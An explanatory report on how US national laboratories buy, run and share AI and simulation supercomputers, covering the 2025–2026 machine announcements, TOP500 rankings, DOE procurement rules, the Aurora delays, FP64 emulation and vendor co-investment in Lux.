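# AI supercomputers at US national laboratories: how they are bought, run and shared with industry

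## The national laboratories and their supercomputers in 2026

A supercomputer is a very large number of computers that work together on one problem. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns most of the US government's largest ones because it inherited the laboratories that designed the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Bomb designers have always had to calculate things they could not easily measure, and the weapons laboratories came to depend even more on computer simulation after the US stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. DOE's civilian laboratories also bought similar machines for research on fusion, climate and materials.

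Since 2025 DOE has been adding machines for artificial intelligence. In one week of October 2025 it announced nine new supercomputers at three laboratories, with partners including HPE, Nvidia, AMD and Oracle (Zhang, 2025, *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs*). A month later President Trump set up the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme that applies AI to science, and the new machines became part of it. The first Genesis Mission supercomputer, Lux, was live by 20 November 2026, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026).

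### Who owns a laboratory and who runs it

DOE has 17 national laboratories. At 16 of them, the government owns the laboratory and pays for most of its work, while a contractor employs the staff and manages it from day to day. The contractor is typically a university or a company formed by universities and research firms. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit research organisation Battelle, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee for DOE's Office of Science (ORNL, 2025). The engineers who look after Oak Ridge's supercomputers are therefore not civil servants. The University of California runs Berkeley Lab. Federal employees run the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

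Two parts of DOE pay for the large computers, for different purposes. The Office of Science funds basic research and oversees ten laboratories, including Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley. Its computing centres are user facilities, where outside researchers can apply for time. They pay nothing if they publish their results and a fee if they keep them private. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons and oversees Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Much of the work on its biggest machines is classified, so outsiders can't simply apply for time.

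Los Alamos, in New Mexico, has computers for both weapons work and scientific research. Its Crossroads machine does weapons calculations, and a planned successor, Mission, will help to assess nuclear weapons without test explosions. Another planned machine, Vision, will succeed Venado and support research on materials, nuclear science and energy, Zhang reported. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California has NNSA's fastest computer, El Capitan, which was built mainly for weapons simulation.

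On the civilian side, Oak Ridge and Argonne each have what DOE calls a leadership computing facility. These centres are for problems too big for other machines, and they give a lot of time to comparatively few projects. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) has run computers for such problems since 2004. OLCF says that its Titan, in 2012, was the first supercomputer to use graphics chips on a large scale, and that its Frontier, in 2022, was the first to manage a billion billion high-precision calculations a second.

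Argonne, near Chicago, has a similarly ranked supercomputer, Aurora. The laboratory also has large scientific instruments, such as the Advanced Photon Source, which produces intense X-rays. Its managers want AI to find patterns in the instruments' data that people could not find by hand. Researchers at Argonne can already send questions to language models and scientific AI models that run on the laboratory's computers. Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* compares this service to cloud access.

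Berkeley Lab's centre, NERSC, serves a much broader range of users. Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025) reports 11,000 of them. NERSC's next machine, Doudna, will connect directly to DOE's experiments and observatories.

### Nodes, GPUs and interconnects

Lux is a useful example because OLCF publishes most of its specifications. It has a little over 500 nodes, each with eight AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs, for a total of more than 4,000 GPUs. A node is one server with its own processors, memory and storage. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip with many small arithmetic circuits that all work at the same time. Chip makers developed GPUs to draw pictures, but they suit any job that applies the same calculation to many numbers at once, as most AI computation does. Alongside the GPUs, an ordinary processor, the CPU, runs the operating system and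 assigns them work.

Each MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes a second. OLCF gives each GPU a 400-gigabit network connection, or 50 gigabytes a second. A GPU can therefore read its own memory 160 times faster than it can fetch data from another node.

Much of the difficulty of supercomputing comes from that gap. In a weather simulation, each GPU holds a patch of the atmosphere, and after every time step it has to exchange data from the edges of its patch with the GPUs holding neighbouring patches. In AI training, each GPU works through its own batch of examples, and the machine has to combine the corrections from all of them before the next batch can start. If the network is slow, thousands of expensive chips sit idle waiting for data.

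Engineers call this network the interconnect, and suppliers compete to provide it. Lux uses Ultra Ethernet, an adaptation of the ordinary Ethernet networking standard. El Capitan and Frontier use HPE's Slingshot, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the notes to a world ranking of supercomputers. Berkeley Lab (2026) reported that its small test system for Doudna has 144 Nvidia GPUs connected by Nvidia's InfiniBand network.

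### Why Lux has three speeds

OLCF gives three figures for the speed of Lux: 317 petaflops, 20 exaflops and 40 exaflops. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as 2.5 times 0.3. A petaflops is 10^15 of these per second and an exaflops is 10^18, so the highest figure is about 126 times the lowest. All three are correct because each applies to calculations in which the computer uses a different number of bits to store each number.

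The 317 petaflops are for FP64, a format with 64 bits. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent (which sets how large or small the number is) and 52 hold the digits. That gives about 16 significant decimal digits, so pi is stored as 3.141592653589793. FP8 has eight bits, which allow only 256 patterns, and in its most precise common version the closest available number to pi is 3.25. FP4 has only 16 patterns. Its usual version represents 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so pi is rounded to 3. Software recovers some of the lost accuracy by giving each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor.

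Low-precision arithmetic is unsuitable for many scientific simulations. A fusion code may advance through millions of small steps, each starting from the result of the last, so rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless. Low precision works better for neural networks because their outputs come from sums over thousands of terms, in which small errors partly cancel out, and training can adjust for some of the remaining error. OLCF accordingly lists the 20 exaflops in FP8 as the speed for training AI models and the 40 exaflops in FP4 as the speed for inference, or running a trained model.

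The figures match the peak speed of one chip multiplied by about 4,060 GPUs. OLCF puts a single MI355X at 78 teraflops (0.078 petaflops) in FP64 and 5 petaflops in FP8, which gives totals of 317 petaflops and 20 exaflops. The 40 exaflops in FP4 work out at roughly 10 petaflops per chip. The chips would reach these speeds only if none of their circuits ever had to wait for data.

Computers process short numbers faster partly because they take up less room. An FP4 number is a sixteenth as long as an FP64 number, so the same memory can deliver 16 times as many each second. Multiplication gains even more because the work grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, as in long multiplication on paper. The circuit for one FP64 multiplication therefore takes the space of dozens of circuits for FP8.

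The rest is a design choice. A chip maker has a fixed area of silicon to divide up, and AMD gave a large share of the MI355X's to the short formats. Discovery, which Oak Ridge expects in 2028, will use a different AMD chip, the MI430X, which AMD advertises as having full native FP64 precision for simulations.

An exaflops figure is nearly useless without its number format. El Capitan is about eight times as fast as Lux on the FP64 test that gave it an official score of 1.809 exaflops. Lux's figure of 40 exaflops is more than 20 times that score, but it is for a different number format.

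### Linpack and the TOP500 list

That test is High Performance Linpack, which the TOP500 project has used since 1993 to rank the world's supercomputers, now every June and November. The computer solves one very large set of linear equations, *Ax = b*, where *A* is an *n* by *n* table of numbers with hardly any zeros. This takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations on any machine, and the score is that number divided by the time taken. The operator chooses *n*, normally making it large enough for the table to nearly fill the memory. A table that filled all 1.1 petabytes of Lux's GPU memory would have almost 12 million rows, and Lux would need about 80 minutes to solve the equations at its measured speed.

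Linpack is an easy test for supercomputers. Its arithmetic grows with *n*³ but its data only with *n*², so the chips do a lot of work on each number they fetch and the slow network matters less. Lux scored 220.79 petaflops on it, about 70% of its peak. Ordinary simulation programs have much sparser data and spend more of their time waiting for it. The TOP500 project publishes another test, HPCG, for these programs. El Capitan scored 17.41 petaflops on HPCG, about 1% of its Linpack score.

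LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, China, leads the TOP500 list of 16 November 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. El Capitan is second with 1.809, Frontier third with 1.353 and Aurora fourth with 1.012. The top ten had not changed since June, when LineShine entered the list and became the first Chinese machine to lead it since 2017. TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems on the whole list, the fewest ever. Lux was one of them, in 14th place. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 new systems a year earlier.

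LineShine's lead depends on the number format used in the test. In a version of Linpack that allows most of the calculation to be done in shorter formats, El Capitan comes first with 16.7 exaflops, followed by Aurora with 11.6 and Frontier with 11.4, while LineShine drops to fourth with 7.92. LineShine has no GPUs, only CPUs with 304 cores each, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the drop to its lack of low-precision accelerators. The three American computers are therefore probably still ahead of the Chinese machine for AI work, though this test also measures equation solving and doesn't involve a neural network.

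Most of the large clusters that AI companies use are not on the list. Submitting a result is voluntary, and The Next Platform notes that many sites don't, including China's national laboratories and a well-known centre at the University of Illinois. Companies have little reason to submit results. A Linpack run takes a machine away from paying work, the result shows competitors how much hardware the owner has, and an AI chip with weak FP64 gets a score that understates its performance on AI work.

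Only a few companies take part in the ranking. Microsoft's Eagle, part of its Azure cloud with Nvidia H100 chips, is seventh with 561.2 petaflops, and the Italian energy company Eni has two machines in the top ten. The record low in new entries is therefore weak evidence that the building of large computers has slowed. The ranking works reasonably well for government machines that do simulation, but it can't show who has the most computing power for AI.

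Specialists have also started to care less about any single performance number. Lockwood (2025) wrote in *SC'25 recap* that, for the first time, one had not dominated the conversation at the year's main supercomputing conference. Lockwood's impression was that the planners of these machines now face trade-offs between simulation and AI, and are beginning to choose AI.

### Which machines are running

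The table lists the main laboratory machines. The date column gives the year the laboratory or DOE first said the machine would arrive or start running, or a dash for the three that were already running when the 2025 announcements began. A month in brackets is the date of the latest official statement about a machine that has not opened.

| Machine | Laboratory | Supplier | Main chips | Announced date | Status in December 2026 |
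|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Livermore | HPE | AMD MI300A | – | Running; 2nd on the TOP500 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | HPE | AMD MI250X GPUs and EPYC CPUs | – | Running; 3rd |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel, on an HPE platform | Intel CPUs and GPUs | – | Running; 4th |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, with HPE and Oracle | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs | Early 2026 | Running; 14th |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Dell | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2026 | Test system on site, full machine still to come (March 2026) |
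| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE | AMD MI430X GPUs and EPYC CPUs | 2028 | Planned; still due in 2028 (July 2026) |
| Mission | Los Alamos | HPE | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 | Planned; full deployment with Vision in 2027 and 2028 (July 2026) |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 2027 | Planned; full deployment with Mission in 2027 and 2028 (July 2026) |
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 2026 | In planning (June 2026) |
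| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | None | In planning (June 2026) |

Some of the machines are running behind their planned dates. Lux opened later in the year than Oak Ridge had intended. Los Alamos wanted both of its machines in operation in 2027, but the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes full deployment as extending into 2028. In July, the first server with Nvidia's new Vera CPU was only about to reach Los Alamos for testing. Discovery seems to be on schedule. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* still gives its arrival date as 2028, though with two years left, there has been little time for delays to emerge.

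The status of Equinox is less clear. In October 2025, Argonne National Laboratory promised in *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* that construction would begin immediately and that the machine would arrive in 2026. By the middle of 2026, it was describing both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages".

The four running machines in the table all use AMD or Intel chips. Five of the other six will use Nvidia's, so the laboratories are about to depend on a supplier that has no part in their fastest computers today. Most of the planned AI capacity is in Solstice, the least certain of the machines, which Argonne announced without a date. It would have about 25 times as many GPUs as Lux.

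## Buying a supercomputer through competitive procurement

DOE still buys its flagship computers through competitive bidding. Officials agree that a new machine is needed, a laboratory invites bids, the winning companies finish designing the chips, and engineers install and test the machine before anyone may use it for science. Oak Ridge invited bids for Discovery in July 2024 and expects outside researchers to start using it in 2029. Lux, which came from a different kind of deal with AMD, took only about 13 months from announcement to operation.

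### DOE's critical decisions

DOE treats a supercomputer as a capital asset and manages it under the same rules as a particle accelerator or a laboratory building. A senior official must approve the project at each of five "critical decisions" before it can continue. Each decision commits more of the department's resources, according to DOE's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets*.

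- CD-0, mission need: DOE agrees that the project has a reason to exist.
- CD-1, alternative selection: DOE has compared the options and has a rough range for the cost.
- CD-2, performance baseline: DOE fixes the scope, cost and schedule.
- CD-3, start of construction: the project may build or buy.
- CD-4, completion: the machine works and can start operating.

DOE's *Mission Need and the Mission Need Statement* tells programme offices to describe the gap between what they can do and what they have to do, without naming equipment. Naming a product this early would largely decide the competition before it started. An office can't ask for 40,000 GPUs, for example, but it can point out that researchers at NERSC request three to ten times as much computing time each year as the centre has (DOE Office of Science, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research FY 2027 Congressional Justification*).

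An order from DOE (2010) requires projects costing more than $50 million to report their progress from CD-0 onwards. After CD-2, they must also compare the budgeted cost of finished work with what they have spent. A team that has spent $90 million on work budgeted at $80 million is over budget, even if most of its total budget is unspent. DOE (2026) issued a new version of the order in August, which keeps the threshold at $50 million or more.

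These rules suit buildings better than computers. An architect can finish the drawings before construction starts, but a supercomputer's design belongs to its supplier and may change until the first chips come back from the factory. DOE lets projects adapt the steps to their needs, according to the physics laboratory Fermilab's *Critical decision overview*, and some projects combine two of them. For the 2027 budget year, which began in October 2026, the DOE Office of Science asked Congress to fund Discovery and Doudna at their CD-2 baselines and described both as entering delivery.

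### Joint purchases and what the machines cost

Laboratories can save effort by buying together, as three did through CORAL, the Collaboration of Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore. A joint purchase needs only one set of requirements and one round of negotiations, and the bigger order gives the laboratories more influence over a chip maker's designs. The Office of Science and NNSA can also combine their purchases this way.

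The first CORAL round led to two IBM machines with Nvidia GPUs, Summit at Oak Ridge and Sierra at Livermore, and to a contract with Intel for Aurora at Argonne. The second round, which began in 2018, led to two Cray machines with AMD chips, Frontier and El Capitan. HPE bought Cray in 2019.

Frontier's contract was worth more than $600 million and El Capitan's about $600 million. Argonne National Laboratory valued Aurora's at more than $500 million. Dividing these prices by the machines' Linpack scores gives about $330 million per exaflops for El Capitan, at least $440 million for Frontier and at least $490 million for Aurora. The comparison is rough because Frontier's price included technology development and none of the figures covers the electricity and staff needed to run the machines.

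Oak Ridge and Argonne have deliberately bought different designs. The DOE Office of Science says this limits its risk and lets it try more kinds of technology. Oak Ridge issued its own request for bids for Discovery.

### How Oak Ridge chose Discovery

UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge, released the request for proposals on 19 July 2024 and gave companies six weeks to respond. A quiet period began that day, during which suppliers could discuss the project only through one named procurement manager. OLCF published its answers to suppliers' questions for every bidder to read, unless a question would have revealed a company's bidding strategy, in which case it answered privately. A company could submit several proposals with different technologies.

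The package contained technical requirements, a price form, benchmark programs and drafts of the contracts the winner would have to sign, including a lease. The computing centres pay for leases out of their annual budgets, which also cover power and staff, so a laboratory can spread the price of a machine over several years. Oak Ridge's centre had a budget of $275 million in 2026.

UT-Battelle wanted Discovery to have three to five times Frontier's throughput on scientific applications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Seeks Proposals to Build Oak Ridge National Lab's Supercomputer 'Discovery'*. According to GIXtools, Discovery also has to handle jobs that need a fifth of its nodes as well as jobs that need all of them, leave room for new kinds of processor, stay within the centre's existing operating and utilities budget, and be running before Frontier is retired.

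Throughput on applications is a more useful target than a Linpack score, because a laboratory that specified only Linpack could end up with a machine that its users find slow. Japan's Fugaku has a third of Frontier's Linpack score but scored higher on HPCG, the test that resembles ordinary simulation programs. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists Fugaku at 16.0 petaflops and Frontier at 14.1. Aurora scores 5.6 petaflops on HPCG, about 0.5% of its Linpack score.

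Laboratories give bidders a set of benchmark applications, which are real or simplified scientific programs. Each bidder runs them on existing hardware and predicts how fast they will run on the hardware it is offering. The laboratory has to judge whether those predictions are believable, and can then write them into the contract so that the supplier is responsible if they prove too optimistic.

The dates for Discovery are these:

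| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Request for proposals, with delivery planned for 2027 or early 2028 |
| August 2024 | Deadline for proposals |
| October 2025 | DOE names HPE and AMD as suppliers, with delivery in 2028 |
| January 2026 | Oak Ridge invites researchers to propose the first applications |
| May 2026 | Oak Ridge due to choose them |
| 2028 | Delivery |
| 2029 | Opening to users |

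OLCF's *DOE opens bids to construct ORNL's next generation supercomputer* (2024) gives the original delivery target, which a delivery in late 2028 would miss by some months. Nearly 14 months passed between the deadline and the announcement. DOE hasn't published a price. Its only figure, reported by Zhang, is "more than $1 billion" of public and private investment for Discovery and Lux together.

### Paying for engineering before a chip exists

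AMD was still developing the MI430X when Oak Ridge chose it for Discovery. The request for proposals included a draft contract for non-recurring engineering, design work that a company does once, however many chips it later sells. DOE has funded such work for many years.

DOE pays for chip design work mostly because of the economics of chips. A new processor costs hundreds of millions of dollars to design, and the cost is much the same whether the company sells ten thousand or ten million. Even a very large supercomputer uses only tens of thousands. A chip maker that considered only its sales would leave out features that only the laboratories want, such as fast FP64 arithmetic or ways to keep a job running on 9,000 nodes when one fails. DOE's funding makes these features worth including. DOE's engineers also learn about the chip years early, while there is still time to change it and to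 start rewriting programs.

The DOE Office of Science argues that its spending also reduces risk for suppliers and helps them start product lines they can then sell to larger markets. This is plausible for the years when GPUs for scientific computing were a small business. The argument is weaker now that AI companies order GPUs by the hundred thousand, because DOE's money matters less to suppliers with such large customers.

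The biggest programme of this kind was the Exascale Computing Project, which started in 2016 and cost about $1.8 billion. It paid for the research that made Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan possible, while the laboratories paid for the machines separately. In 2017 its PathForward programme promised $258 million over three years to AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia for work on processors, memory, networks and energy use. The companies had to pay at least 40% of the total cost, which brought it to at least $430 million. AMD and Cray later built Frontier.

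Much of the rest went on software. Research teams rewrote more than 20 scientific applications, on subjects from earthquakes to nuclear reactors, and produced about 70 shared tools and libraries. One of them, Kokkos, lets programmers write code once and run it on GPUs from different makers. This mattered because most GPU programs at the time were written for Nvidia's chips, and none of the three exascale machines uses them. The computing centres still maintain the project's software, and the DOE Office of Science calls it critical to their operations.

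### Installation, acceptance and retirement

A laboratory often installs a small machine first to practise on. Berkeley Lab's test system for Doudna, called Cech, uses Nvidia chips from the generation before Doudna's. Berkeley Lab and Dell have used Cech to go through everything from delivery to software setup before Doudna arrives.

After the machine is installed, engineers run acceptance tests. They check that every function works, that the benchmark applications run as fast as the supplier promised, and that the machine can handle a realistic mix of jobs for weeks without failing too often. The laboratory formally accepts the machine only when it passes, and part of the payment usually depends on acceptance.

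The first scientific users get a lot of computing time before the machine opens to everyone, and in return they put up with faults. Oak Ridge is preparing Discovery's first applications through the Center for Accelerated Application Readiness. Bronson Messer, the centre's director of science, said in OLCF's *Call for proposals open to develop Discovery supercomputer's first science applications* (2026) that these projects will be the first to use Discovery to generate data for training AI.

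Laboratories retire old machines when electricity and repairs cost more than the results justify. Oak Ridge switched off Summit in November 2024, after about six years. Frontier will be about seven years old when Discovery opens, and the overlap between the two machines gives researchers time to move their programs.

### Doudna, Mission and Vision

The next flagship supercomputers at Berkeley and Los Alamos will all use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, which combines a CPU called Vera with a GPU called Rubin. The purchases have otherwise differed.

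In May 2025, DOE announced the contract with Dell for Doudna, NERSC's next supercomputer. Doudna is intended to deliver more than ten times the performance of NERSC's present machine, Perlmutter, according to MeriTalk's *DoE, Dell, NVIDIA to Build NERSC's Next-Gen Supercomputer*. NERSC wanted a flexible machine because its users' programs vary so much.

When Los Alamos announced Mission and Vision in October 2025, it said the project depended on "anticipated future funding" from Congress. Its spokespeople didn't give Zhang any figures for what the laboratory or the companies would pay. HPE completed Mission's predecessor, Crossroads, in 2022, so the weapons programme gets a new machine about every five years.

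Los Alamos calls its work with Nvidia codesign, meaning that the laboratory's programmers help decide what goes into the hardware. Galen Shipman, who plans the laboratory's advanced computers, told the Department of Energy that the work had focused on needs other products didn't meet, such as fast access to memory.

### Aurora's six-year delay

A laboratory that orders a machine built around an unfinished chip risks the chip never arriving, as happened with Aurora. Argonne announced Aurora in April 2015 as part of CORAL, with Intel as the main contractor and Cray as the manufacturer. The machine was to have a peak speed of 180 petaflops and arrive in 2018. The Next Platform describes a design with about 50,000 of Intel's Knights Hill processors, a type of chip with many small CPU cores.

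Intel cancelled Knights Hill in 2017 (Shilov, *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel's 7nm Setback*). DOE and Intel then agreed on a new machine with a new kind of chip. In 2019 they announced a contract of more than $500 million for Aurora, which was to arrive in 2021 and reach one exaflops.

The second design needed a large GPU called Ponte Vecchio, and Intel fell behind on the manufacturing process for it. Tom's Hardware's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers* reports that this delayed completion to 2023. In June of that year, workers installed the last of 10,624 blades, thin servers that slide into a rack. Each blade weighed over 70 pounds and held two CPUs and six GPUs, according to The Next Platform.

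Aurora then needed another 18 months of work. In June 2024 it passed one exaflops on Linpack, about half its peak speed. ALCF, Argonne's computing centre, reported that the laboratory finished the acceptance tests in December 2024 and opened the machine in January 2025. That was six years later than first planned.

Argonne got a machine with about 11 times the peak speed of the one it first ordered, but its researchers had no new flagship system during the delays. Some had prepared programs for Knights Hill, a processor that Intel never sold. Argonne could have done little about either delay, because Intel dropped Knights Hill for commercial reasons and then had trouble in its factories. Since Intel made both the CPUs and the GPUs, Argonne couldn't keep half of the design and change the rest.

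DOE as a whole suffered less because Oak Ridge had chosen a different supplier for Frontier, which reached an exaflops two years before Aurora. DOE will have less of that protection in the next generation. Doudna, Mission and Vision all need Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, so a serious fault in those chips would delay all three, and only Discovery would be unaffected.

### How much FP64 to ask for

A newer problem for laboratories is that chip makers are giving less and less silicon to 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), because most customers for big GPUs want them for AI. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the following speeds for recent chips.

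| Chip | FP64 speed (teraflops) | Where it is or will be |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | Lux |
| Nvidia B200 | 40 | Same family as the chips for Equinox and Solstice |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.3 | Same family as the chips for Equinox and Solstice |
| Nvidia Rubin | 33 | Doudna, Mission and Vision |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | None of the main laboratory machines |

Nvidia's B300 performs 64-bit floating-point (FP64) arithmetic at about one-thirtieth the speed of the B200, a chip in the same family. AMD is splitting its range into the MI455X for AI and the MI430X for customers who need FP64.

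Chip makers can defend these cuts by arguing that most scientific programs spend their time waiting for memory, so extra FP64 circuits would sit idle, or that software can build accurate FP64 results out of low-precision arithmetic. Świrydowicz and her co-authors, who all work for AMD, dispute both arguments. AMD hopes to sell the MI430X to buyers who agree with them, but their criticism applies just as much to AMD's own MI455X.

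Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program's speed depends on the chip and on how many operations the program does for each byte it fetches. Rubin can do 33 trillion FP64 operations and read 22 trillion bytes a second, so arithmetic limits programs that do more than 1.5 operations per byte. The threshold is 0.21 on the MI455X and nearly 10 on the MI355X. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of code from 11 applications and benchmarks on AMD's current chips and found that memory limited most of them. They calculate that arithmetic would limit about 50 of the 131 on Rubin and roughly 100 on the MI455X.

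This point is fair about the MI455X but less so about Rubin. A program with three operations per byte would reach 24 teraflops on the MI355X, where memory limits it, and 33 on Rubin, where arithmetic limits it. On the MI455X it would reach only 5. The MI355X is faster than Rubin only for programs with more than about four operations per byte.

### Emulating FP64 with the Ozaki scheme

The other defence relies on a method that the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012. It multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) by splitting high-precision numbers into pieces short enough for low-precision circuits.

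A calculator that can multiply only two-digit numbers can still be used to find 1234 × 5678 exactly. You split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, work out 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78, then shift the results into the right columns and add them up to get 7,006,652. This takes four multiplications instead of one. The first version of the scheme, Ozaki I, does the same with whole matrices. To match FP64, it splits each matrix into seven or eight slices of 8-bit integers, so it needs up to 64 multiplications between slices, although programs can skip those whose results are too small to affect the answer.

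The more recent Ozaki II uses remainders. For example, to multiply 17 by 23, we can divide each by 7, 8 and 9 and keep only the remainders, which are 3, 1 and 8 for 17 and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying them in pairs and taking remainders again gives 6, 7 and 4. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one whole number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 has those three remainders, and it is 391, the product of 17 and 23.

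A GPU does the same with divisors close to 256, so that every remainder fits into 8 bits. The product of sixteen such divisors is more than 10^37. The product of two 53-bit integers is less than 10^32, so many thousands of these products can be added without ambiguity. Ozaki II therefore needs about 16 small matrix multiplications where Ozaki I might need 64.

Both versions add work, because the GPU must split the numbers first and reassemble them afterwards. As in Linpack, the work of multiplication grows with the cube of the matrix's size, while this extra work grows only with its square. Emulation can therefore be worthwhile for large matrices, but for small ones, or for simple additions, the preparation takes longer than the calculation.

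### Speed and accuracy in tests

Świrydowicz and colleagues timed Ozaki II on three GPUs. The table gives speeds in teraflops for matrices with 1,024 and 32,768 rows. The emulation used 16 divisors and 8-bit integers on the first two chips, and 12 divisors and FP8 on the GB300, which contains the B300 chip.

| Chip | Native, 1,024 rows | Emulated, 1,024 rows | Native, 32,768 rows | Emulated, 32,768 rows |
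|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 38 | 7 | 66 | 134 |
| Nvidia B200 | 27 | 8 | 36 | 127 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 74 |

On large matrices, the emulation was twice as fast as native FP64 on the AMD chip and 3.5 times as fast on the B200. Both speedups are about half of what the 8-bit circuits would allow in theory. The speedup of 67 times on the GB300 is so large mainly because the chip's native FP64 is slow. Nvidia advertises 200 teraflops of emulated FP64 for Rubin, six times the native speed.

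Emulation also takes up memory. Two matrices with 40,960 rows and their product need about 37.5 gigabytes in FP64 and about 120 gigabytes when emulated with 16 divisors. A scientist whose problem only just fits in the GPU's memory would have to shrink the problem or use more GPUs.

The accuracy of emulated FP64 depends on the numbers in the matrices. Emulated and native results agreed closely in most of the AMD team's tests. Unlike the native results, the emulated ones were also identical on all three GPUs. The team then multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which mathematically leaves the product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before, but the emulation became less accurate and was clearly wrong once the powers reached about 2^34 or 2^-34.

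This happens because FP64 stores an exponent with every number, and 8-bit integers have none. The emulation has to use one scale for a whole row, so a row with both huge and tiny numbers loses the digits of the tiny ones. The lost digits usually don't matter, but if a tiny number is multiplied by a huge one from the other matrix, the product can be as large as any other, and it will be wrong.

In *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores*, Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) call emulation with a fixed number of slices unsafe. Their software instead works out how many slices each multiplication needs. For a row and a column, it adds the largest exponent in each and subtracts the largest exponent among their products. If the row is (2^100, 1) and the column is (1, 2^100), the result is 100 + 100 − 100, so the software must keep 100 extra bits. If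 the column is (2^100, 1), the result is 100 + 100 − 200, or zero, so it needs no extra bits. When a calculation would need too many slices, the software uses native FP64 instead.

The checks added less than 10% to the running time. With them, Schwarz and colleagues still multiplied matrices up to 2.3 times as fast as native FP64 on Nvidia's GB200 and up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation and server chip with little FP64 capability. The checks largely resolve the accuracy objection, but they rely on native FP64 as a fallback. On a B300, speed would drop to about one teraflops whenever the data were difficult.

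Some real applications already work well with emulation. MuST, a program that calculates how electrons behave in materials, spends much of its time inverting matrices. In *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026), emulation made that step 1.7 times as fast on average, with an error of about 10^-10, no bigger than the usual difference between two computers or compilers. *Mixed-precision ab initio tensor network state methods adapted for NVIDIA Blackwell technology* (2025) reports that emulation can be accurate enough for demanding quantum chemistry. Even FP4 may be usable. In *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*, Hayashi (2026) found that an FP4 version ran slightly faster than an existing FP8 version on a large problem.

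The remaining disagreement is about how much of scientific computing suits FP64 emulation. Matsuoka (2026), in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, argues that the main types of matrix-based calculation can all be broken down into FP8 multiplications, so they no longer require FP64 hardware. Matsuoka lists exceptions and doesn't claim to cover all of scientific computing. The AMD team estimates that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Matrix multiplication was not dominant in ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks they sampled.

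That sample probably makes emulation look less useful than it is. It includes fluid flow, particle transport and molecular dynamics, but no program for calculating electrons in materials or molecules. Emulation has had its best results so far in that field, which uses a lot of computing time at centres such as NERSC. For the rest of the laboratories' work, the AMD team seems to be right, because software can't recover the missing FP64 speed in a simulation that rarely multiplies large matrices.

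DOE is buying some of each. Oak Ridge specified how fast applications must run, let bidders choose the method, and is getting a chip with plenty of native FP64. The Los Alamos weapons programme is taking more of a risk with Mission. Each of its Rubin GPUs has about half the native FP64 speed of an El Capitan chip for ordinary, non-matrix calculations, but can read its memory about four times as fast. Mission will be a good purchase if memory speed is the main limit on weapons software, as it was for most of the code in the AMD tests. Direct comparisons won't be possible until the MI430X is available in 2027.

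## Machines co-financed by chip and cloud companies

In October 2025, on the same day it named the suppliers of Discovery, DOE announced a smaller machine called Lux. Unlike with Discovery, AMD would pay part of the cost of Lux and receive part of its computing time. DOE calls this a public-private partnership, but "vendor co-investment" is more exact. A day later, DOE announced a similar agreement with Nvidia and Oracle for Equinox and Solstice, two much larger machines at Argonne.

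Lux is running, but it has only about 4% of the GPUs in the two agreements.

### How the Lux agreement works

In an ordinary purchase, the government pays for a computer and its researchers get all of the computing time. For Lux, AMD provides some of the capital. Oak Ridge provides a building with enough electricity and cooling, which a chip company can't easily get at short notice. It also provides staff who have run very large computers for two decades.

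Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, said in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that the laboratory is leasing Lux, operating it, and supplying the data, space, power and cooling. DOE's announcement doesn't identify the owner of Lux, which could be AMD, HPE or a finance company. The draft contracts for Discovery also included a lease, but a laboratory normally keeps all the computing time on a machine it leases, and Oak Ridge has only half of Lux's time for DOE's own programme.

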